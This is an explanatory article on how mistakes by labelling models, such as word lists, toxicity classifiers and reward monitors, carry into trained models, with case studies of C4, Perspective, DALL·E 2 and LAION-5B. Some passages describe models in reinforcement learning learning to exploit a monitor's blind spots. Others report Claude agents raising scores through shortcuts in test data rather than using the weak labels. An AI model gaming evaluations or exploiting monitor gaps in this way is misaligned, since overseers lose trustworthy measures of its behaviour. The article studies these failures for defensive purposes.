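# Error propagation when auxiliary models define what training should remove

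## How a labelling model's mistakes reach the trained model

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict large amounts of text, mostly from the web. Developers do not want the finished model to have all of that knowledge. Some of the text would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer system, and some is abuse that the model could later reproduce. In later stages, the model practises on tasks and can pick up behaviour that developers also want to remove, such as cheating on those tasks.

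Developers cannot read hundreds of millions of documents, or every reply that a model produces during training, so they use another program to sort them. A *labeller* is any auxiliary program whose output determines what training removes or penalises, such as a word-list filter, a small classifier (a model that only assigns categories) or a second large language model. The *removal target* is the knowledge, text or behaviour that the developer wants the trained model not to have. In practice, training removes whatever the labeller flags, which never exactly matches the removal target. The number of labelling mistakes is only one factor in how much of this mismatch reaches the trained model.

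### From a written policy to a trained model

Two projects have published most of their labelling chain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train a language model that lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to train one that does not produce harmful or toxic text, and scored 600 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of training data for harm.

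Both chains start from a policy that states what counts as part of the removal target. Maini and colleagues used a prompt describing a scale of harm from 0 to 5. O'Brien and colleagues took their policy from WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge related to weapons, whose makers had sorted research papers into 24,453 that contain such knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. If the policy defines the target wrongly, a labeller could apply it perfectly and still remove the wrong text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe this kind of error in their own filter. They wanted to remove dangerous capabilities, but they trained their classifier to find text about related knowledge.

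People or a large language model then label examples according to the policy. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 score about 10,000 documents. O'Brien and colleagues combined the expert-sorted papers with about 75,000 web pages judged by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For a *constitutional classifier*, a language model both writes and labels the training examples from a written list of rules. Two sorts of error can enter at this step. Annotators get items wrong, and each language model does so in its own way, so choosing a model means choosing "a particular error profile" (*Benchmark Illusion*, 2026). The examples can also cover too little. Nearly all the expert-sorted documents were scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear on the web in a lecture transcript or an exam question. O'Brien and colleagues tried to close that gap by having a smaller Llama model rewrite the papers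 as lectures, exams and articles.

Running a large language model over a whole corpus takes too much computation, so researchers use the labelled examples to build a labeller that needs less. Maini and colleagues trained a small text classifier. O'Brien and colleagues used two stages. Llama first extracted a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from the weapons-related papers. Any document containing two or more of those terms then went to a small classifier trained on the labelled examples. The full two-stage version added 0.83% to the computation used to train the model. Errors arise at this step because a small model or a word list relies on surface features that merely accompany the removal target. The blocklist includes "bioinformatics" and "viral evolution", for example, which also appear in plenty of harmless biology texts.

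A classifier of this kind gives each document a score, and the developer removes documents that score above a *threshold*. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a very low score could get a document removed. They say they preferred to filter too much. Maini and colleagues also favoured removing more, scoring each document with two labellers and keeping the higher score. Changing the threshold doesn't correct mistakes in how the classifier ranks documents. It only affects whether the developer wrongly removes more documents or wrongly keeps more.

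Then comes the removal step, of which there are five common forms:

- The developer drops every flagged document before training begins.
- The developer masks flagged tokens, so that the model learns nothing from those words but still learns from the rest of the document.
- In *gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, flagged examples may change only a set-aside part of the network, and the developer deletes that part afterwards.
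- In unlearning, the developer trains an already finished model further in order to suppress what it knows about a *forget set*, the examples that show the method what to remove.
- In reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs and training strengthens the ones that score well, a *monitor* judges the outputs or the model's internal activations, and flagged behaviour costs the model reward.

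Removing knowledge from a model involves a *forget domain*, the subject matter the model should be bad at, and a *retain domain*, the subject matter it should keep. The two are usually related, so a model that has lost the virology relevant to weapons may also have lost some of the virology a medical student needs.

### Misses, over-removal and the threshold

A *miss*, or false negative, is an item in the removal target that the labeller fails to flag. *Over-removal* is the removal of false positives, the harmless items that the labeller flags. *Recall*, also called the true positive rate, is the share of the removal target that the labeller flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that belong to the removal target. People easily confuse precision with the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that the labeller flags. When the removal target is rare, a labeller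 can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision, because even a small share of the harmless items can outnumber the target items it catches.

Take a corpus of 1 billion documents in which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and a labeller with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 | 999,000,000 |
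| All documents | 10,940,000 | 989,060,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The labeller passes 99% of harmless documents, but only 950,000 of the 10,940,000 documents it removes are harmful, a precision of 8.7%. Precision is this low because there are 999 harmless documents for every harmful one. A developer might accept this, since the filter removes only 1.1% of the corpus. The 50,000 harmful documents it misses may be the greater worry. If a lower threshold raised recall to 99% and the false positive rate to 5%, the misses would fall to 10,000, but the filter would remove nearly 50 million harmless documents and precision would drop to 1.9%. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) regard this trade-off as inevitable in pretraining, where the size of the data forces developers to use keyword filters and lightweight classifiers.

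Precision this low also occurs in practice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) applied the classifier released by Maini and colleagues to another corpus, where it put 4.7% of documents in the harmful range. Claude Opus 4.6 then re-read 975 documents from the classifier's top class, "severe". It confirmed 2.7% of them as severe and rated 61% as benign, including domain-registration records, search-engine spam, safety data sheets and source code. The rest fell in between, so 2.7% understates how often the classifier had found something at least mildly objectionable, and the judge was itself a language model. The project could tolerate the false positives because it inserted a short reflection instead of deleting flagged text, and a needless reflection on a safety data sheet does little harm. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it gives no estimate of how many harmful documents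 the classifier missed.

The measured precision of O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist depends heavily on the test set. On papers from the benchmark and their rewritten versions, they measured 98% recall and 58% precision. Adding web pages labelled by Llama lowered precision to 44%, the figure Shilov and colleagues quote. But roughly two in five documents in each test set belong to the removal target, a far larger share than on the web. The blocklist had flagged all of the roughly 75,000 web pages that Llama labelled, and Llama put only about 11% of them in the removal target. If those labels are correct and the pages are typical of flagged web text, the blocklist's precision on the web is close to the 8.7% in the worked example.

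The blocklist had already flagged the 1,027 weapons-related web pages that were added to the recall test, so none of them could be a miss. Adding them raised recall from 98.02% to 98.21%, which is exactly the effect of adding 1,027 items with no misses. The 98% therefore describes only scientific papers and rewrites of them. It is unknown how many relevant web pages contain fewer than two of the listed terms.

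### Random errors and blind spots

Recall measures what share of the target items a labeller finds, but not which ones it misses. *Random errors* follow no pattern that a model could learn. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) traces them to ambiguous texts, inconsistent human judgements and randomness in language models' answers. A *blind spot* is a systematic error in which the labeller regularly misses a recognisable kind of item. The guide's examples of systematic error involve particular topics, linguistic styles and demographic groups. High average performance can hide a blind spot, as *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) stresses for image classifiers, because the affected items may be a small part of the test set.

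If the million harmful documents are divided equally into 20 topics, each has 50,000. Random misses would let through 5% of each topic, or 2,500 documents, give or take about 50. A labeller with a blind spot may instead catch every document in 19 topics and miss all 50,000 in the twentieth. Recall is 95% in both cases, and the other figures in the table above are also the same. But in the second case the model trains on every harmful document about one topic, instead of a small share from each, and a test score averaged over the 20 topics would barely reflect this.

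The harm from over-removal also depends on how the errors are distributed. Losing 9.99 million harmless documents at random hardly matters, because they are only 1% of the corpus, but if they all come from one dialect or one branch of biology, they may be most of the corpus's material in that dialect or on that branch.

Real labellers fall somewhere between the two extremes, but there are good reasons to expect their errors to depend on the content of what they label. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a statistical test on Clothing1M, a widely used dataset with real labelling errors. The test rejected the assumption that the errors were independent of the items' content. The survey also reports that some methods for picking out correctly labelled examples do considerably worse on content-dependent errors than on random ones.

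### Copying, averaging out and exploiting

What a model does with wrong labels became the subject of a research programme in 2023, for a reason that had little to do with filtering. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a team at OpenAI, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they let a small model supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label fresh examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a large model, the student, on those labels alone, and for comparison trained the same large model on correct labels. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

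PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the performance of the large model when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that only reproduced its supervisor's labels would score 0.

The students did better than that. With labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language classification tasks. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of two replies people prefer, training without this term recovered only about 10% of the gap.

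The students still copied some of their supervisors' errors. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some errors. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

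The experiments that matter most for labellers are in an appendix, where Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. When they flipped labels at random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When the supervisor was a simpler model that the student could imitate perfectly, the student hardly improved on it. When they flipped the labels of the longest texts, the student learned the error quickly. In an extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's label into every prompt, which made imitation trivial, and the average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

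Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong at random. In any group of similar examples, the correct label still has a large majority, and nothing in the text indicates which examples are mislabelled, so the best fit to the labels is the correct rule. If the wrong labels are all on long texts, length predicts the error, and the best fit to the labels reproduces it. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a strong result for random errors. With K categories and errors spread evenly over the incorrect ones, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as data grows, as long as the error rate stays below (K − 1)/K, which is one half for a harmful-or-harmless decision. The proof does not extend to errors that depend on the content.

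Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, have since turned this into an exact statement for a simple class of students, linear learners that minimise squared error. In the basic case the labeller's error splits into a part that the student is able to represent and a part that it is not. Writing ‖·‖² for the mean squared size of each part,

labeller's error = ‖representable part‖² + ‖unrepresentable part‖²

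student's error = A + ‖representable part‖²

where A is the error that would remain even with perfect labels. The student filters out the unrepresentable part and inherits the rest in full. Accuracy measures the sum, so it cannot tell a developer how much will be inherited. In one of their constructions the labellers have an average squared error of 5 in both of two settings, and the student ends up at 3 in one and 6 in the other. Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data settles which setting one is in. Some trustworthy labels are necessary.

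Adding more of the labeller's output does not help indefinitely either. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studied a linear student with the same capacity as its teacher. The student beat the teacher only with an intermediate number of teacher-labelled examples, because too few gave it too little signal and too many made it inherit the teacher's noise. In a second model, with a student larger than its teacher, more labels could help once the student's size had become the limiting factor. Linear regression is very different from a language model, but the paper cites an earlier large study of language models trained on other models' outputs, which found that the advantage eventually vanished there too.

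A student model has the best chance of correcting its labeller when the two make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found this across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, using a measure of shared mistakes that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. They also found that the mistakes of leading models grow more alike as the models improve. If that continues, a language model that labels data for another of the same generation is likely to make similar mistakes to the model it labels for.

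*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, made progress on correcting structured errors directly. Two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods on a pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how often the weak model errs on each kind of example and discounted its labels accordingly. When Wen and colleagues tried that method on a production-scale Claude model, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out enough of what the larger model knew, but for now correcting structured errors at scale is unproven.

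All these results concern students that train on the labels themselves, such as a small classifier learning from GPT-4's scores or, more loosely, a model that a monitor rewards and penalises. They do not cover filtering. A model trained on a filtered corpus sees only the text that got through, never the labels, so correct labels cannot offset the 50,000 missed documents, and the model learns from whatever those documents contain. Random misses are still better than a blind spot, but only because they are diluted, and dilution may protect larger models less. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip past a filter. Gradient routing partly addresses this, since a missed example can still change mainly the set-aside part of the network. Experiments with deliberately wrong labels can measure how well that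 works.

In reinforcement learning, the model can also learn to exploit a labeller's errors, because it produces the outputs that the labeller judges and training reinforces whatever scores well. If an unwanted behaviour scores well because the labeller misses it, the behaviour becomes more common. A blind spot that covered one output in a thousand at the start of training may cover far more by the end, whereas in a fixed corpus the number of documents in a blind spot stays the same. Random misses are much harder to exploit, because the labeller still penalises the same behaviour most of the time.

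Wen and colleagues saw how readily an optimising system finds such openings, although their Claude agents exploited the test data and no monitor was involved. The agents were supposed to get more out of weak labels. On a set of mathematics problems, they noticed that the most frequent answer was usually correct. On a set of programming problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models tended to be right. Either shortcut could raise the score without using the weak labels.

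## Toxicity and explicit-content filters that also removed minority groups

Filters for obscene and abusive language are some of the earliest well-documented cases of over-removal that mainly affected particular groups. Around 2020, developers cleaned web text with word lists and small classifiers, and researchers later worked out whose writing had been removed. Those filters are dated, but developers still filter explicit content automatically. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes automated filtering of "not safe for work" content from the model's pretraining corpus.

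### The word list behind C4

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that was used to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, two of the largest language models of their time. To remove offensive language, its makers deleted every page that contained any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally written to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without this filter and compared the two versions.

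The word list reduced C4 from 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. It removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the removed pages were on average about three times as long as those that remained. This flaw is predictable, since a single listed word is enough to remove a page and longer pages have more chances to contain one.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, health, law and politics. C4's makers also wanted to remove hateful and obscene text, so 31% is not the list's precision, but they presumably did not intend to delete medical pages. Of the identity terms the team checked, words for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. The team also read a sample of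 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

The gaps between varieties of English were even larger. The team measured them with a statistical model, built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data, that assigned each page to the variety it most resembled.

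| Variety of English | Share of its pages that the word list removed | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

These are removal rates, not error rates, since some of the removed pages did belong to the removal target. A model built from tweets may also classify web pages poorly. But if the list had removed only offensive pages, such pages would have to be nearly seven times as common in African American English as in White-aligned English. A simpler explanation is that the list includes a reclaimed slur that people find less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, and matching words ignores who is speaking.

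A developer could easily overlook this loss. About 255,000 pages in African American English survived, so the list must have removed roughly 185,000. That is less than 1% of everything it removed, so a spot check of 100 removed pages would probably turn up one of them or none. The problem would show up only in error rates measured separately for each group. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists on web text, partly because the lists also miss a lot, since people can be hateful by insinuation without using any listed word.

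### How the bias got into the classifiers

Toxicity classifiers can weigh a word against its context, but they still learned these mistakes from the people who labelled their training examples. Sap et al. (2019) found that in several widely used hate speech datasets, annotators' toxicity ratings correlated with surface markers of African American English. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English or came from someone who identified as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found systematic racial bias in all five.

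Sap et al. also tested a remedy by drawing annotators' attention to a tweet's dialect, which made them significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. At least part of the error therefore came from annotators who did not recognise the dialect and mistook ordinary expressions for insults.

The choice of examples adds a further bias. Abusive comments often target minorities, so a word like "gay" appears unusually often in the toxic part of a dataset, and a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity. The best-known case is the Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. A model trained on such labels tends to copy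 these errors. Reward models can have a similar dialect bias.

### What the trained models lost

In 2021, two teams measured what happens to a language model when developers use such classifiers to make it less toxic. Both teams measured how well the model predicts a text. A model's *loss* on a text is the average of −ln p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

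*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. All four relied on the same set of labelled online comments. One trained GPT-2 further on the non-toxic comments, and the others used a classifier or a second language model to steer or select its output. To compare dialects fairly, the researchers paired harmless tweets in White-aligned English with equivalents in African American English. They also collected harmless tweets that mention a minority identity, with words like "gay" or "Muslim".

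Detoxification made GPT-2 worse at predicting all of these texts, but more so for some than others. With PPLM, a method in which a toxicity classifier adjusts the model's internal activations, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English tweets and 4.3 on tweets with identity mentions. With GeDi, whose strength can be adjusted, the gap between the dialects grew as the strength increased. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. After strong detoxification with GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high.

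Perplexity probably exaggerates the effect of a method like GeDi, which directly changes the model's output probabilities. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite. Xu and colleagues therefore also asked crowdworkers to compare how the detoxified models and the original GPT-2 continued 100 half-tweets. All four methods made the output less toxic. The continuations were consistently worse when the prompt was in African American English, and the most common failure was a change of subject. Workers preferred GeDi's output for staying on topic only half as often for prompts in African American English as for prompts in White-aligned English.

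In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested filtering a model's original training data, which none of these methods had done for GPT-2. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, then trained it again from scratch on three filtered versions, each of which left out every page whose Perspective score exceeded a threshold. To measure toxicity, they had each model continue every prompt 25 times and recorded how often at least one of a prompt's continuations scored above 0.5.

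| Threshold | Share of C4 kept | Toxic output after a toxic prompt | Toxic output after a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

The filter worked, but its strictest threshold discarded 78% of C4, even though the corpus had already gone through the word list and only 0.6% of its pages scored 0.5 or more. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its loss rose by 7% on the pages least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be. A shortage of data alone is unlikely to explain this difference.

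Filtering also worsened the model's predictions more for some groups of people than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. In both cases, the filter created a disadvantage that the original model did not have. It widened an existing disadvantage for African American English, since the unfiltered model already had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in that dialect, compared with 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English.

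A small difference in loss doesn't prove that a filter is fair, however. Welbl and colleagues show this for filters that reject a model's outputs. If such a filter accepts at least a share ε of the outputs, it can raise the loss per token by at most

−(ln ε) / n

on a text of n tokens. With ε = 0.25 and n = 100, that is 0.014, far too small to notice. The bound holds whatever the filter rejects, even if it rejects every text about female actors. Welbl and colleagues warn that the loss can hide similar problems when developers filter the training data.

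### When the filter is also the examiner

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training data and to grade the models, as much of the field did. After strong detoxification, their human raters judged most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

Human raters also disagreed with Perspective about dialects. When the team prompted the filtered model with tweets, Perspective flagged toxic output for 22% of the prompts in African American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. The human raters' average toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error. Much of the gap was therefore probably Perspective's error. A developer who trusted Perspective might have concluded that the model needed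 more filtering and removed still more harmless text.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 29 of them, researchers used it to filter training data, and in 61 to evaluate language models. If a developer uses it for both, the evaluation cannot reveal the filter's mistakes, because both follow the same scores. Theirs is a position paper that brings together other teams' measurements, and it lists several kinds of error that matter for filtering:

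- Perspective overrates the toxicity of African American English, of text about LGBTQ people and of reclaimed slurs, but it misses much of the hate directed at marginalised groups. The same communities can lose their own writing from the corpus while abuse against them stays in.
- It rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. An abusive word in Hindi scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97, so almost any threshold would remove the English and keep the Hindi.
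- It scores only the first 501 characters of a text, and Jigsaw's documentation does not mention this. If a developer submits whole web pages, everything after the opening lines is a blind spot.
- Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark.

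Because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were or exactly what it told them, outsiders can measure these disparities but cannot trace their cause. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026, without direct support for moving to another tool. Outsiders will then be unable to measure the disparities either, but Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million short texts from 77 datasets for comparison with later classifiers.

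The replacements do not clearly solve the problem. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's own competition data, so it inherits that data's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent. Newer safety classifiers such as Llama Guard take a written definition of harm as part of their input. A developer can correct a bad definition without retraining the classifier, but the result then depends on who writes the definition. Old classifiers also stay in use. Maini and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that modern pretraining corpora still relied on a toxicity classifier from 2019.

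### How OpenAI rebalanced the training data for DALL·E 2

Image filters can skew a dataset in the same way. In 2022, OpenAI described how it had removed violent and sexual pictures from the hundreds of millions of captioned images it used to train DALL·E 2, which generates images from text.

OpenAI first wrote a specification of each category and collected a few hundred examples that belonged to it and a few hundred that did not. It trained a classifier on them, then improved it in rounds by having people label more images, chosen in two ways. To reduce false positives, it set the threshold low enough for nearly 100% recall and had people label the flagged images, most of which were harmless. This method could not find images the classifier missed, so OpenAI also trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which violent or sexual images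 they tended to get wrong. It then searched the unlabelled images for similar ones and had people label those. Because this search starts from known mistakes, it could still miss a type of image that had no labelled example.

For the final filter, OpenAI chose a threshold that favoured recall over precision, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to remove something it has already learned. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

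To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit material. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy generated more men than women, and the filtered copy generated almost only men. The filter had probably caused this by removing a larger share of the images of women, since it cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifier might also be biased.

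The caption counts explain only part of the effect. If both words had been equally common before filtering, the filter would have lowered the share of "woman" from 50% to 47.8%, which is too small a change to explain by itself why the model drew almost no women as chief executives. The filter may have removed women much more heavily in some contexts than in others, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance, but OpenAI's figures don't show which.

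OpenAI's repair was to give more weight to the kinds of image that the filter had thinned out. It trained a second classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets to estimate which dataset an image came from. The weight of an image x is

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that an image came from the unfiltered dataset, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Training then multiplies the loss on that image by 4, which has the same effect as showing it four times.

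OpenAI illustrates the problem with cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset has 500 photos of each, and a filter wrongly removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. The table shows the formula's results, assuming the second classifier can only distinguish cats from dogs.

| | Before filtering | After filtering | Probability of "unfiltered" | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
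| Cats | 500 | 250 | 3/7 | 0.75 | 187.5 |
| Dogs | 500 | 125 | 3/5 | 1.5 | 187.5 |

Dogs make up 1/2 of the dataset before filtering and 1/3 after, so the probability for dogs is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5. Each remaining dog now counts twice as much as each remaining cat, which restores the original balance.

The method depends on a fairly weak classifier. A perfect one would learn exactly which images the filter removes, so every image that survived would get the same weight, 0.375 in this example, and the imbalance would remain. OpenAI wanted the classifier to pick up only broad categories, so it used a simple linear one on top of a small version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

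With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" came within 1% of their original values. When OpenAI trained the filtered model further using the weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had revealed the bias. The weights were meant only to undo the filter's effects, so the original preference for male chief executives remained. Reweighting also cannot restore what the filter deleted. The 125 surviving dogs get more weight, but any breed that the filter removed completely is still missing.

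According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI later addressed the cause more directly by making the filters for its next model less selective, which provided more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. The model also had safeguards outside the training data, such as refusals by ChatGPT. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) noted that nobody had yet assessed how filtering with CLIP, a common way to select image data, changes which demographic groups a dataset contains.

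### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Filters can also miss the material they are meant to remove, as an audit of LAION-5B showed. This public dataset for training image generators such as Stable Diffusion consists of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, according to LAION (2023), the non-profit organisation behind it. LAION says that it developed its own filters, and it also ran a safety classifier that tagged links as "not safe for work". Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a report for the Stanford Internet Observatory, nevertheless documented child sexual abuse material in the dataset. The Decoder reported at least 1,008 confirmed images and possibly thousands more suspected cases.

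According to an account in the AI Incident Database, Thiel took links that LAION's classifier had tagged as unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection then validated the matches. Thiel also looked for images that resembled the ones he had found.

The safety classifier had flagged the matches found among tagged links, but the same tag covered legal pornography and abuse images, and the tagged links stayed in the dataset. A developer who dropped every tagged link would have avoided those images. Because the search began with tagged links, it cannot measure how many abuse images the classifier had passed as safe. Fingerprints also cannot identify an image that no one has catalogued. The confirmed count is therefore a minimum.

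It amounts to about one image in 5.8 million. With a target that rare, nearly everything a classifier flagged would be harmless, so fingerprints and human checks are very useful here. The effect on the trained models is uncertain. According to the report, as quoted by 404 Media, the images do not necessarily influence a model drastically if it can already combine the concepts of children and sexual activity, but they probably have some influence. Repeated copies are a particular concern because they reinforce the images of specific victims. LAION took the dataset down after the report and later released a cleaned version.

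### Models that cannot recognise what they never saw

Moderators want language models to recognise abuse, but even a filter that made no mistakes may make a model worse at this, because the model would be trained on very little abuse. Later filters could also become less accurate, because developers now use language models as labellers.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on a version of C4 made without the word-list filter. They removed pages that scored above various Perspective thresholds, and also tried an *inverse filter*, which removed the least toxic pages. They then trained each model further on the same labelled examples, so any remaining difference had to come from pretraining. Heavier filtering made the models produce less toxic output but also made them worse at detecting toxicity.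 The model trained with the inverse filter did best on every detection dataset.

Filtering also made the models worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. At a threshold of 0.9, which removed 5% of the data, average performance on question answering fell by 0.7%. At 0.3, which removed 39%, it fell by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller amount of data may be responsible. But performance rose by 1.7% with the inverse filter, which removed 8% of the data, so the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation.

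Welbl and colleagues saw a similar, modest effect. A toxicity classifier built on their model's internal representations had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for one built on the most heavily filtered model.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They suspected that a model with few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so that suppressing it damages other abilities. If a model represents each feature i as a direction vᵢ of length 1, their measure of *entanglement* is the largest overlap with any other feature:

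Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

If a model has more features (N) than dimensions (M), some features must overlap. The highest entanglement among them is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 for the team's toy model, with its 12 features and 4 dimensions. The toy model's ordinary features had an entanglement of about 0.8. Features with little training data had more, but the gap between the two shrank as the team added data.

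For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it detected toxicity. Adding 4chan text also made the models easier to detoxify, up to a certain amount. The next table gives the average toxicity of the models' output on one of the two test sets, as scored by Perspective from 0 to 100. "Steering" means shifting the model's internal activations away from toxicity while it generates text, and preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two replies.

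| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Weak steering gives the most useful comparison because it left both models about equally good at predicting ordinary text, while strong steering damaged the 4chan model considerably more. The benefit of steering began to shrink with more than 10% 4chan data. These models are small, the best proportion of 4chan data for a large model is unknown, and the grader has all the faults described above. The result also doesn't justify a careless filter, because Li and colleagues added toxic text in known amounts, whereas a labeller that misses one kind of toxic text lets through an unknown amount of it.

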